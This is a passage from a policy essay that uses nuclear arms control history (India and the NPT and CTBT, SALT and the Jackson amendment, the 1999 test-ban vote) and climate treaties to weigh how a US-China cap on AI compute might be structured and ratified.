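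Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable and announced no negotiations on arms reductions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the conditions for formal three-way disarmament talks did not yet exist (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces. A freeze would be worse for Beijing than an equal ceiling, because China would have to stop at its present size while the United States kept six times as many warheads.

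Trump's remarks gave a hint of what China might accept. On the morning of the summit, he told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they said they would, but asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he said afterwards it was very hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half. On his figures, such a deal would leave the United States with 2,000 warheads and China with about 620, or 31 percent as many, roughly double the present ratio.

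If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing would accept lasting inferiority in nuclear weapons on the right terms, even at a ratio only half as good as the one Japan resented. But the account is secondhand, and China may have set terms that it did not expect Washington to accept, as it did in 1963.

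## Why did India call the nuclear treaties apartheid?

India made many of the same complaints about the nuclear order as China, but stayed outside it, while China stopped denouncing the order once it was among the countries favoured. India had no bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and under the treaty's definition, building one later could not make it a recognised nuclear power. Its diplomats compared this to apartheid, South Africa's legal system of racial separation. A compute cap agreed between Washington and Beijing could draw the same complaint, because it would affect about 190 countries that had not negotiated it.

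### A rule that divides states by date

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the NPT's cut-off date of January 1, 1967. A country given a low ratio, as Japan was in 1922, can ask for a better one at the next conference, and a country under a common ceiling can grow towards it, but no country can meet a deadline that has already passed. Weiss (2010) writes in *India and the NPT* that India's position was "probably set in concrete" once the cut-off became clear.

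India's complaint predated the treaty. In 1956 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, warned the conference setting up the International Atomic Energy Agency that the world was dividing into atomic "haves" and "have-nots".

The word "apartheid" came later and at first had a narrower meaning. India wanted the right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging and mining. The United States proposed to supply them as a commercial service instead. India's delegation called such offers "atomic apartheid" in the negotiations of 1967 and 1968, according to *NPT@50*, an archival study from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. But a nuclear device that can dig a canal can also be used as a bomb, so even with this narrower complaint India was defending something close to a right to nuclear weapons.

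### India's case against the treaty

India argued in public that the NPT dealt with only half the problem. The treaty banned the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, which diplomats call horizontal proliferation, but did not ban countries that already had them from building more, which they call vertical proliferation.

In September 1967, India's negotiator, V.C. Trivedi, argued that the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries was connected to the existing nuclear powers' continued production (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). British and French delegates had once warned that more countries would make bombs unless the existing nuclear powers stopped production. Production continued, and France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Trivedi wanted to freeze existing stocks and ban all further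 manufacture.

Such a freeze would have left India with no warheads and the United States with roughly 30,000, so India was not demanding parity, at least in public. It objected to promising to stay at zero while other countries' arsenals grew. Weiss reports that Trivedi compared the nuclear powers to a 17th-century Indian emperor who banned drinking though he was a drunkard himself.

Some delegates called it unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to limit themselves. Trivedi replied that it was equally unrealistic to expect threatened countries to welcome a treaty that limited only them. He saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

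Article VI of the final text was meant to meet this objection. It commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical target. A non-nuclear member that builds a bomb has plainly broken the treaty, while a nuclear power that builds thousands more can say it is still willing to negotiate. India called the promise an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". In 1996 the International Court of Justice said unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it set no date either.

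India was right about the short run, as the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled in the two decades after the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Washington and Moscow then made deep cuts, and each now has fewer warheads than it had in 1968. The cuts came through separate treaties and the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed.

### What Indian officials wrote in private

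Azim Husain, an ambassador who had represented India in the talks, was less respectful of India's case in a top-secret note to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi (Husain, 1968, in *NPT and Security Assurances*). He listed four public objections: the treaty did not stop vertical proliferation, had no real link to disarmament, hampered peaceful nuclear energy and imposed inspections only on countries without weapons.

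Husain then argued against the first objection. Most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons, and even Romania and Brazil, its fiercest critics, had proposed no amendment to stop vertical proliferation. India could keep using the argument to justify its refusal, but it should know that its posture was "purely tactical". Husain also recorded that both superpowers had privately told India that they had to keep their lead over China. China was not going to sign, so a halt in American and Soviet production would have helped the neighbour that India feared most.

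He advised against making too much of the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India better security guarantees, which would remove its reason for refusing. The delegation's final orders, in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968), were to vote for any popular amendment that strengthened disarmament and then explain that it did not go far enough. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, thought it was "safe to predict" that any such amendment would fall short.

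The government had clearly decided to refuse the treaty before it chose its arguments, but that doesn't mean it had decided to build a bomb. Haksar wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone else but that having them was neither necessary nor desirable, and Husain worried about encouraging demand for a bomb at home. They wanted to keep the option open. On June 12, 1968, the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was one of 21 countries that abstained.

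### The test-ban fight of 1996

The 1996 test ban, the CTBT, would require every country to stop testing, without dividing them by date. But by then the five recognised powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests and India only one, so India saw it as another treaty that would preserve their advantage.

India had called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, and it was active in the CTBT negotiations. In January 1996, according to the Acronym Institute, it proposed tying the treaty to a timetable for nuclear disarmament and adding explicit language against new kinds of weapons. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, asked for negotiations on the timetable to begin early that year.

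The nuclear powers would not agree to one. In a June 20 speech, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Ghose announced that India could not sign the treaty as it stood. She called it a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty" because it left the nuclear powers free to refine their weapons in laboratories. According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted to drop the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover computer simulation and "subcritical" tests, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The loophole would have been much less useful to India, which had data from only one explosion.

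Ghose also said that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, openly or secretly, and that India could not accept restraints on its own capability while others refused to disarm. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American disarmament ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty only to keep its nuclear option. Ghose had already said much the same about India's motive, but she blamed the countries that would not give up their weapons.

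The quarrel worsened over the conditions for the treaty to take effect. All 44 countries named in the text had to ratify it, including the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel. Ghose had warned that India would not accept any language affecting its sovereign right to stay out. "You are giving us a veto we do not want," she said, according to Inter Press Service.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, later called this a "coercive clause", inserted at China's insistence, and argued that it broke the rule that a treaty can't impose obligations on a country that hasn't joined. His legal argument seems weak, because the clause did not require India to do anything. But he had a point politically, since any country that wanted the treaty in force now had a reason to press India to sign.

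The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva worked by consensus, which allowed India to block the text in August. Australia then took an identical text to the General Assembly, where India had no veto. At a press conference recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Ghose asked how anyone could negotiate in good faith in Geneva if countries that disliked the outcome could go elsewhere.

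On September 10 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists only Bhutan and Libya as voting with India against it. Five other countries abstained and 19 did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996).

India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said that almost every non-aligned country that spoke in the debate had raised the same objections as India. If so, most of them thought the treaty was unfair but voted for it anyway, presumably because they preferred an unfair test ban to none. The treaty had 178 ratifications by September 2025, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), but it is still not in force.

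### Five tests and an essay

India tested five nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan tested its own later that month. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) made the case for India's tests in an American journal that autumn. Singh asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five permanent members of the Security Council safer.

By then "apartheid" referred to the whole nuclear order. Singh described a zone of nuclear protection running from Vancouver to Vladivostok. The United States also protected Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out. In his account, India could have lived with an undeclared capability until 1995, when the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, which he thought made the five arsenals permanently legitimate.

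The South African comparison fits this argument badly. Opponents of apartheid wanted to abolish its racial categories, but Singh, in a section headed "Join the Club", announced that India had moved into the privileged category. India could also refuse to sign the NPT, a choice black South Africans did not have with the pass laws.

Other explanations of the tests barely mention the treaties. Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that relations with China had improved and that the nuclear threat to India had fallen. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the country needed nuclear weapons and to a public desire for international recognition.

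India's next actions are the best evidence that its objections to the CTBT were not its only reasons for opposing the treaty. It announced a moratorium on testing, and Singh wrote that this met the treaty's basic obligation. Yet India had won neither the disarmament timetable nor the ban on laboratory work that it had considered essential in 1996. In *The Pralay Mythology*, a later discussion published by Outlook India, one participant said of the 1996 talks that "we had no intention of going along with CTBT".

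India's argument can be sound even if it is self-interested, because the NPT does give five countries a privilege based on when they first tested nuclear weapons.

### Did refusal pay?

Refusing the treaties hurt India for a long time. India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control such sales. Weiss writes that decades of lost nuclear trade significantly slowed India's nuclear power programme and harmed other high-technology industries. After the 1998 tests, the United States added economic sanctions, most of which it lifted in 2001.

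India was still refusing to join the NPT in 2006, when Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament there was "no question" of joining as a non-nuclear state while others kept their weapons, according to the Global Security Institute. Two years later, at Washington's urging, the suppliers exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors and kept its weapons. The treaty still does not recognise India as a nuclear power, but the country had obtained most of the benefits of recognition.

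India's refusal benefited it 34 years after its first nuclear explosion, but India owed the exemption largely to its size and to Washington's wish for a partner against China. Pakistan also refused the NPT, and the suppliers have given it no such exemption. Pakistan's bomb was another drawback of India's refusal, because it offset much of India's advantage in conventional forces.

### Why most countries signed

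Most countries without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal bargain because it made them safer. In 1968, after almost five weeks of debate in which more than 70 delegations spoke, the Finnish delegate told a UN General Assembly committee that support for the treaty's main purpose was nearly unanimous.

The acceptance condition explains why they and India decided differently. A country with no serious prospect of a bomb gave up very little by promising not to build one, and in return its neighbours made the same promise. India had scientists who could build a bomb, and China, the neighbour it feared most, had already tested one and could keep it under the treaty. The treaty could have protected India from a Pakistani bomb, but Indian governments rejected regional disarmament because it would have left China's weapons in place.

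An ally's nuclear weapons made it safe for Japan and West Germany to sign the treaty, and Singh might reply that the same was true of many other countries. But nearly all of Africa joined as well, and Singh's own map shows Africa without such protection.

### Third countries and a compute cap

A compute cap that bound only the United States and China would leave other countries free to add computing power. Companies could then put their new data centres in India or the Gulf, so the American and Chinese governments would soon want to extend the cap to those countries.

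The form of the limit would matter greatly to a country with very little compute. If the United States had 70 units of compute, China 10 and a third country 1, a worldwide freeze would hold the third country at 1. A common ceiling of 100 units would not limit it for almost four years, even if its compute grew at the recent world rate. A rule that allowed large data centres only in countries that had them by a certain date would repeat the feature of the NPT that India found hardest to accept.

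India has already faced the prospect of such a division. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let about 18 close allies buy American AI chips freely and set quotas for most other countries, including India. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power and talent are scarcest. He was asking for a share of the technology, which leaves open whether India would accept a limit that came with that share.

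India might well welcome a cap that bound only the two leaders. On nuclear weapons, it still supports negotiations among the countries with the largest arsenals, according to *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025) from its Permanent Mission to the UN. But Husain's note suggests that a country that fears China may privately prefer a large American lead to any cap that lets China catch up, whatever it says in public about equality.

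A country that refused an AI agreement today would also be in a weaker position than India was in 1968. India could make its own plutonium, but only a few countries can make advanced AI chips, and even China struggles to make them without foreign machines. The United States and its allies could therefore use export controls to enforce a cap on India even if it didn't sign.

Compute caps would limit something with far more civilian uses than a bomb, so the closer parallel is India's complaint about peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV of the NPT addresses that complaint by recognising every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and promising exchanges of equipment and knowledge. A compute agreement could similarly guarantee smaller countries enough chips for ordinary commercial and scientific work. Its drafters would also be wise not to copy the CTBT's list of 44 countries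 that must all ratify before it takes effect, which has allowed a handful of them to block the treaty for thirty years.

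## Why does Washington insist on equal numbers or better?

A compute cap would have to satisfy the United States as well as China. Under the Constitution, a president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting to make a treaty, so 34 senators can always block one. In 1972 the Senate advised presidents never to accept a lower limit than the Soviet Union's. Applied to AI, that advice would rule out some caps that look fair, even though the United States is far ahead. The American government now also seeks more than equality in AI.

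### The agreement that gave Moscow more missiles

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It was half of SALT I, a package named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) lists 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines for the United States. The Soviet Union had about 1,618 and 740. Either side could add some submarine launchers, but only by scrapping the same number of older ones, so the totals stayed at 1,710 and 2,358, which gave the Soviet Union a legal right to 38 percent more launchers.

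Nixon could accept this because the United States led in most of what the agreement didn't count. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. In a memoir excerpted by the Ford Library, Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, wrote that the United States had far more long-range bombers and had fitted almost half its missiles with MIRVs. These let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The Soviet Union had deployed no MIRVs. American aircraft based in Europe could also reach Soviet territory, and Britain and France had their own nuclear forces. The main Soviet advantage in quality was heavier warheads.

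The United States would probably have done worse without the agreement. Soviet land-based missiles had been increasing by about 200 a year while the American number did not change, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Five more years at that rate would have given the Soviet Union about 2,600, or two and a half times the American total. In launchers, the United States was the trailing side and falling further behind, which is when a freeze is most attractive. The House of Representatives approved the agreement by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*.

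### Senator Jackson's amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who favoured high defence spending, thought the American advantages would not last. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, in a remark that the Congressional Record (1972) reprinted from the press. He was soon proved right about MIRVs, which the Soviet Union first tested in August 1973, according to *SALT II*, the Defense Department's history of the next round of talks.

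Jackson could not defeat the Interim Agreement, so he attached an amendment to the resolution approving it. The amendment asked that any future treaty set limits on American "intercontinental strategic forces" at least as high as those on Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35. It was only advice, like the Senate's 1997 resolution on climate talks, but any president who ignored it could expect trouble getting the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), Michael Krepon argues that Jackson also wanted to be the one to judge whether later presidents had followed it.

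The word "intercontinental" mattered because it left out the American aircraft in Europe and most of what Britain and France had. Jackson also kept changing what had to be equal, so a treaty could meet one of his definitions and fail another. In early August 1972 he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. A week later he wanted negotiators to consider throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, and by September he had added bombers.

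### The price of equality at Vladivostok

In October 1974 Brezhnev offered a ten-year deal that would allow the Soviet Union 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and the United States 2,200. He described the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. According to the Defense Department history, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Ford that planned American forces came to only 1,976. Even reaching 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying new ones the country didn't need. Kissinger saw no real military danger in the gap of 200, but he advised Ford to hold out for equality because of the "adverse political reaction" at home.

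Ford and Brezhnev met the next month near Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev asked whether the Soviet Union could have more launchers and the United States more missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds but that it was impossible domestically. Ford agreed with him on the substance, and feared that opponents would use an unequal deal to elect an administration less interested in good relations with Moscow.

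Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that his own leaders would face awkward questions too, about American bases in Europe and British and French weapons. Equal totals would leave these out. The American delegation had used much the same reasoning in 1936 against Japan's demand for equal fleets.

Brezhnev gave way, and each side was limited to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Ford publicly announced "firm and equal limits" in remarks published by the Ford Library.

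Insisting on equal limits led to a high ceiling. The Soviet Union had to remove about 300 launchers, by Ford's account, but the American limit was 424 more than the Pentagon planned to have. The American military had been willing to accept an even higher ceiling. In 1973 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that equal totals, even at 2,500, mattered much more than avoiding a large number. A common ceiling on compute would face similar upward pressure. Unless the United States agreed to shut down data centres, the ceiling could not be lower than the compute it already has, and China could add compute for years before reaching it.

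The SALT II treaty, which President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, kept equal totals, but Krepon reports that Jackson still found it far short of his standards. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

### A test ban that favoured the United States

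The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) contained no unequal numbers for senators to object to, and its supporters argued that it would preserve the American lead in warhead design. The Senate still rejected it on October 13, 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, 19 short of the 67 required, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

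Opponents thought other countries could cheat. The Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was secretly carrying out very small tests at its Arctic site. President Bill Clinton's officials replied that tests too small to detect were not militarily significant, and that the treaty would provide 321 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections.

Opponents also worried that American weapons would deteriorate. Without test explosions, the government would have to rely on a $4.5 billion-a-year programme of simulations and laboratory experiments. James Schlesinger, Ford's defence secretary at the time of Vladivostok, told senators that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline and the programme would not be fully working for another ten years. The directors of the three weapons laboratories said the country was entering "uncharted waters", but they supported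 the treaty on condition that Congress funded the programme and attached six safeguards, one of which provided for withdrawal if a vital weapon could no longer be certified.

India had refused the same treaty because it thought laboratory work would let the Americans go on improving their weapons. American opponents of the treaty doubted that laboratory work could even keep existing weapons reliable. They seem to have been too pessimistic, since by early 2026 the United States had gone 33 years without an explosive test and still relied on its arsenal.

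Party tactics made the defeat worse. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had held the treaty there for two years while he waited for Clinton to submit two unrelated agreements. All 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings, and one of them threatened to block other business, but they did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican, had collected 42 votes against the treaty. When the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold a vote after only 18 hours of debate, the Democrats could hardly refuse what they had been demanding. Clinton soon asked for a postponement, and 62 senators said they would prefer one, but a few conservatives withheld the unanimous consent it required. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

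Partisanship doesn't fully explain the vote, because many of the Republicans who voted no still wanted the United States to keep its voluntary moratorium on testing, according to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). They objected to making the moratorium permanent, which would have kept the country from resuming tests later.

These senators expected V(c), the value of the American position under the treaty, to fall over time as weapons aged and rivals cheated. A leader can therefore refuse a cap that preserves its lead at signing, just as a trailing state can refuse one because it expects to catch up. A compute cap would probably raise both fears that defeated the test ban. Senators would ask whether China had hidden data centres, and whether American laboratories could stay ahead without the larger training runs they were used to.

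### "On an equal basis"

In October 2025 President Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear until February 6, 2026, when DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump was referring to tests Russia and China had carried out despite their own moratoria (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). DiNanno accused China of a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its testing with "decoupling", which muffles the seismic signal from an explosion.

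*Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests* (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called the accusations unfounded and said China was keeping its commitment not to test. The international organisation that runs the monitoring stations had detected two tiny seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day DiNanno named. But its network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said the data alone could not establish their cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

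An inspection might have done so, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and the United States and several other countries are preventing that by refusing to ratify it. The Senate's doubts about verification in 1999 have therefore helped prevent inspections, the best means of verification.

DiNanno made a similar complaint about New START, the treaty with Russia that had expired the day before. The treaty covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but "exactly zero" Chinese ones, and he said China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to build up its arsenal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said true arms control was "impossible" without China, according to Kimball (2026), *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*.

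In 1972 Jackson wanted equal numbers because the Soviet Union had more missiles. In 2026 the United States has about six times as many warheads as China, so accepting equal numbers would be a concession. American officials now complain of unequal obligations, because a treaty restrained the United States but not China, its fastest-growing rival. A common ceiling would answer that complaint by binding both countries. But it would not stop China's "breakout growth", which DiNanno also wants to address. He quoted the National Defense Strategy's hope for peace with China "on terms favorable to Americans and acceptable to the Chinese".

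The size of the American lead also depends on what one counts. Kimball estimates that China has 550 strategic launchers and the United States fewer than 800, a ratio of less than 1.5 to 1. A senator could call China a distant third by warheads or a near equal by launchers. The compute gap also depends on the measure, because China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of their total performance.

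### For AI, Washington wants a lead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, declared American dominance of AI as its aim. A government with that aim has no reason to accept parity. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued from the same aim when he opposed a moratorium in September 2026.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes the fullest argument for widening the American lead before any agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he estimates that China is about eight months behind and thinks much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. If China saw itself falling rapidly behind and feared American AI, he expects it would have little leverage in the talks and would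 accept limits of its own in return for even modest limits on the United States. He also thinks China would keep its word, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating.

McGuire rejects loosening export controls and letting China catch up, which he considers a gamble on Beijing's goodwill. He also rejects waiting for an AI disaster to change Chinese minds, though he believes the Cuban Missile Crisis changed minds in Washington and Moscow. When the United States and China held talks on AI safety in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire takes this as evidence that Beijing sees such talks as a way to get technology.

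McGuire's plan resembles Goldstein and Salib's throttling proposal and has the same weakness, because a larger lead would give the United States less reason to limit itself. McGuire names one reason that would still apply if the lead grew: terrorists could use either country's models to make a biological weapon. That is a good reason to agree on safeguards for dangerous models, but a much weaker one for the leading country to limit its own stock of chips.

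American practice has been less consistent than the Action Plan or McGuire's advice. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in December 2025, which a government determined to maximise its lead would not have done. Still, the administration justified its changing export rules as ways to stay ahead, and no senior official has proposed equal compute as a goal.

### Could a common ceiling win 67 votes?

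Jackson's rule and the demand for a lead would rule out different caps. Suppose again that the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10. The table shows four possible agreements. The last gives the two countries equal computing power but counts it in chips, assuming a Chinese chip does half the work of an American one.

| Agreement | American limit | Chinese limit | American lead in computing power if both reach their limits | Meets Jackson's rule? |
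|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 70 units | 10 units | 7 to 1 | Yes |
| Naval ratio of 1922 | 100 units | 60 units | 1.7 to 1 | Yes |
| Common ceiling | 100 units | 100 units | None | Yes |
| Equal computing power, counted in chips | 100 chips | 200 chips | None | No |

A common ceiling on compute meets Jackson's rule because the American limit is no lower than the Chinese one. A senator who wants to preserve the present lead would still vote against it, since it would let China's compute grow tenfold and that of the United States grow by less than half.

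The agreement that counts chips would be the hardest to defend in the Senate, even though it would give China no more computing power than the common ceiling. Like SALT I, it would allow the rival a larger number to make up for lower quality, and opponents could attack it simply by quoting the two figures. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to count operations per second instead of chips or electrical power, though performance is harder to inspect from outside.

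The two-thirds rule means that a treaty almost always needs votes from both parties. If the president's party held 55 seats and all its senators voted yes, the treaty would still need 12 of the other 45. In 1999 Clinton needed 22 senators from outside his party and got four. A common ceiling would have the best chance if hawkish senators trusted the president, there was a strong shared fear of AI, and the ceiling was so high that nobody expected China to reach it soon, though a ceiling that high would do little to slow anyone down.

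The Senate's power to block a treaty can help American negotiators. At Vladivostok, Ford and Kissinger got a better number by saying, truthfully, that they could not get a worse one approved. A president could likewise tell Beijing that he could not get a common ceiling approved, and hold out for something closer to a freeze. Chinese negotiators would have to judge whether this was a real constraint or a bargaining position. It could easily be both, since 34 senators can block a treaty.

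### An agreement without a treaty

Nixon did not submit the Interim Agreement as a treaty. Because it was limited in scope and duration, the secretary of state recommended that Congress approve it by joint resolution. A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate.

A president probably could not avoid Congress altogether. The law in 1972 forbade disarmament except by treaty or act of Congress, according to the Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty*. Commercial data centres probably would not count as arms under such a law. But private companies own most American AI chips, and a president would very likely need new legislation to stop them from buying more.

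The easier route also did not protect Nixon from Jackson, who attached his amendment to the joint resolution. Congress could do the same to a compute agreement, for example by approving a temporary cap on condition that the next one preserve the American lead. A five-year limit on compute would also be hard to present as a minor interim step. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI computing power would increase almost 400-fold in that time, and a cap could prevent nearly all of that growth.

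The two presidents could exchange promises without asking Congress, but Washington distrusts informal promises. Brezhnev suggested something similar in 1974, when he offered to accept equal limits in the treaty if Ford promised, in a separate letter, not to use the last 200 launchers. Kissinger told him that such a letter would be dangerous and might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it. DiNanno complained in Geneva that the United States had destroyed thousands of short-range nuclear weapons after a political pledge in 1991, and that Russia had not kept its side.

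A formal agreement would be more durable, but not permanent. The Interim Agreement let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Six months was a short time to build missile silos, but at recent rates the world's AI compute grows by about 80 percent in that time, and the United States acquires most of the new compute. If Washington withdrew, China would have to start expanding again from whatever chip industry it had kept during the cap.

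## Does climate diplomacy offer a model for unequal duties?

American senators have insisted on equal numbers in arms treaties, but the United States joined the 1992 UN climate convention, which sets unequal duties. Under the convention, all countries share responsibility for limiting global warming, but those that industrialised first must act first. China has relied on this principle for more than thirty years, and in that time it has moved from having no target to promising to cut its emissions. A similar compute agreement would restrain the United States now and China later, which would address Beijing's main objection to a freeze.

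### Why the richer countries went first

Under Article 3 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so developed countries should take the lead (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*).

The preamble, reproduced by the United Nations (1992), gives the reasons. Developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so emissions from coal burned in Manchester in 1900 are still warming the planet. Emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and Global Issues' *UN Framework Convention on Climate Change* summarises the preamble as saying that these countries' share of the total would have to grow to meet "social and development needs". The phrase "respective capabilities" makes wealth a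 further consideration, since a rich country can replace a coal plant with less hardship than a poor one.

These reasons don't always apply to the same countries. Qatar, for example, is rich but had emitted little by 1992. The negotiators avoided the problem by writing a list of industrialised countries, called Annex I. It consisted of the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, together with the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe. The other 129 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, counted as developing, according to the Congressional Record (1997). South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but is still in the developing group, because the convention has no rule that automatically moves a country out of it. Before the next round of talks, the United States suggested "graduation requirements" for developing countries, according to the U.S. *Senate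 Report 105-54*, but the negotiators did not adopt any.

### China's targets since 1997

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries only. The American target was an average of 7 percent below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012. China took on commitments later, in stages.

| Year | China's commitment | Effect on total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | None under Kyoto | No limit |
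| 2009 | Cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020 | Total can grow with the economy |
| 2014 | Stop the growth of carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 | Total can reach any level first |
| 2016 | Same peak date, under the Paris Agreement; cut emissions per unit of output by 60–65% from 2005 to 2030 | As above |
| 2021 | Peak before 2030; cut emissions per unit of output by more than 65%; reach carbon neutrality before 2060 | As above, with a distant end point |
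| 2025 | Cut all greenhouse gases to 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | First absolute reduction |

China's 2009 target was for emissions intensity, meaning emissions divided by economic output. An economy that triples in size while halving its intensity emits 50 percent more. By 2020, China's intensity was 48.4 percent below its 2005 level, according to a *Q&A* by Carbon Brief, a climate news site. China therefore beat its target while its total emissions rose by well over half.

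The peak date came from a joint announcement by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in Beijing in November 2014, in which the United States promised to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent between 2005 and 2025. The following year, both countries took those promises into the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) notes that in September 2025 Xi announced the first target that firmly constrains China's total emissions. It covers every sector and all greenhouse gases, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China's new climate commitments*. But Xi gave no baseline year, and China had not declared that its emissions had peaked. Many analysts thought emissions might have peaked in 2024, according to Eco-Business' *China commits to emissions-cutting targets for first time*. The analyst Lauri Myllyvirta told Eco-Business that the accompanying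 wind and solar target implied adding less than 200 gigawatts a year, compared with 360 in 2024. Myllyvirta expected China to exceed the target "dramatically".

Others consider the main target more demanding. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Can China's Emissions Plan Change the World's Climate Future?* points out that gases other than carbon dioxide are harder to cut, so a 7 to 10 percent reduction across all greenhouse gases usually requires a larger carbon dioxide cut.

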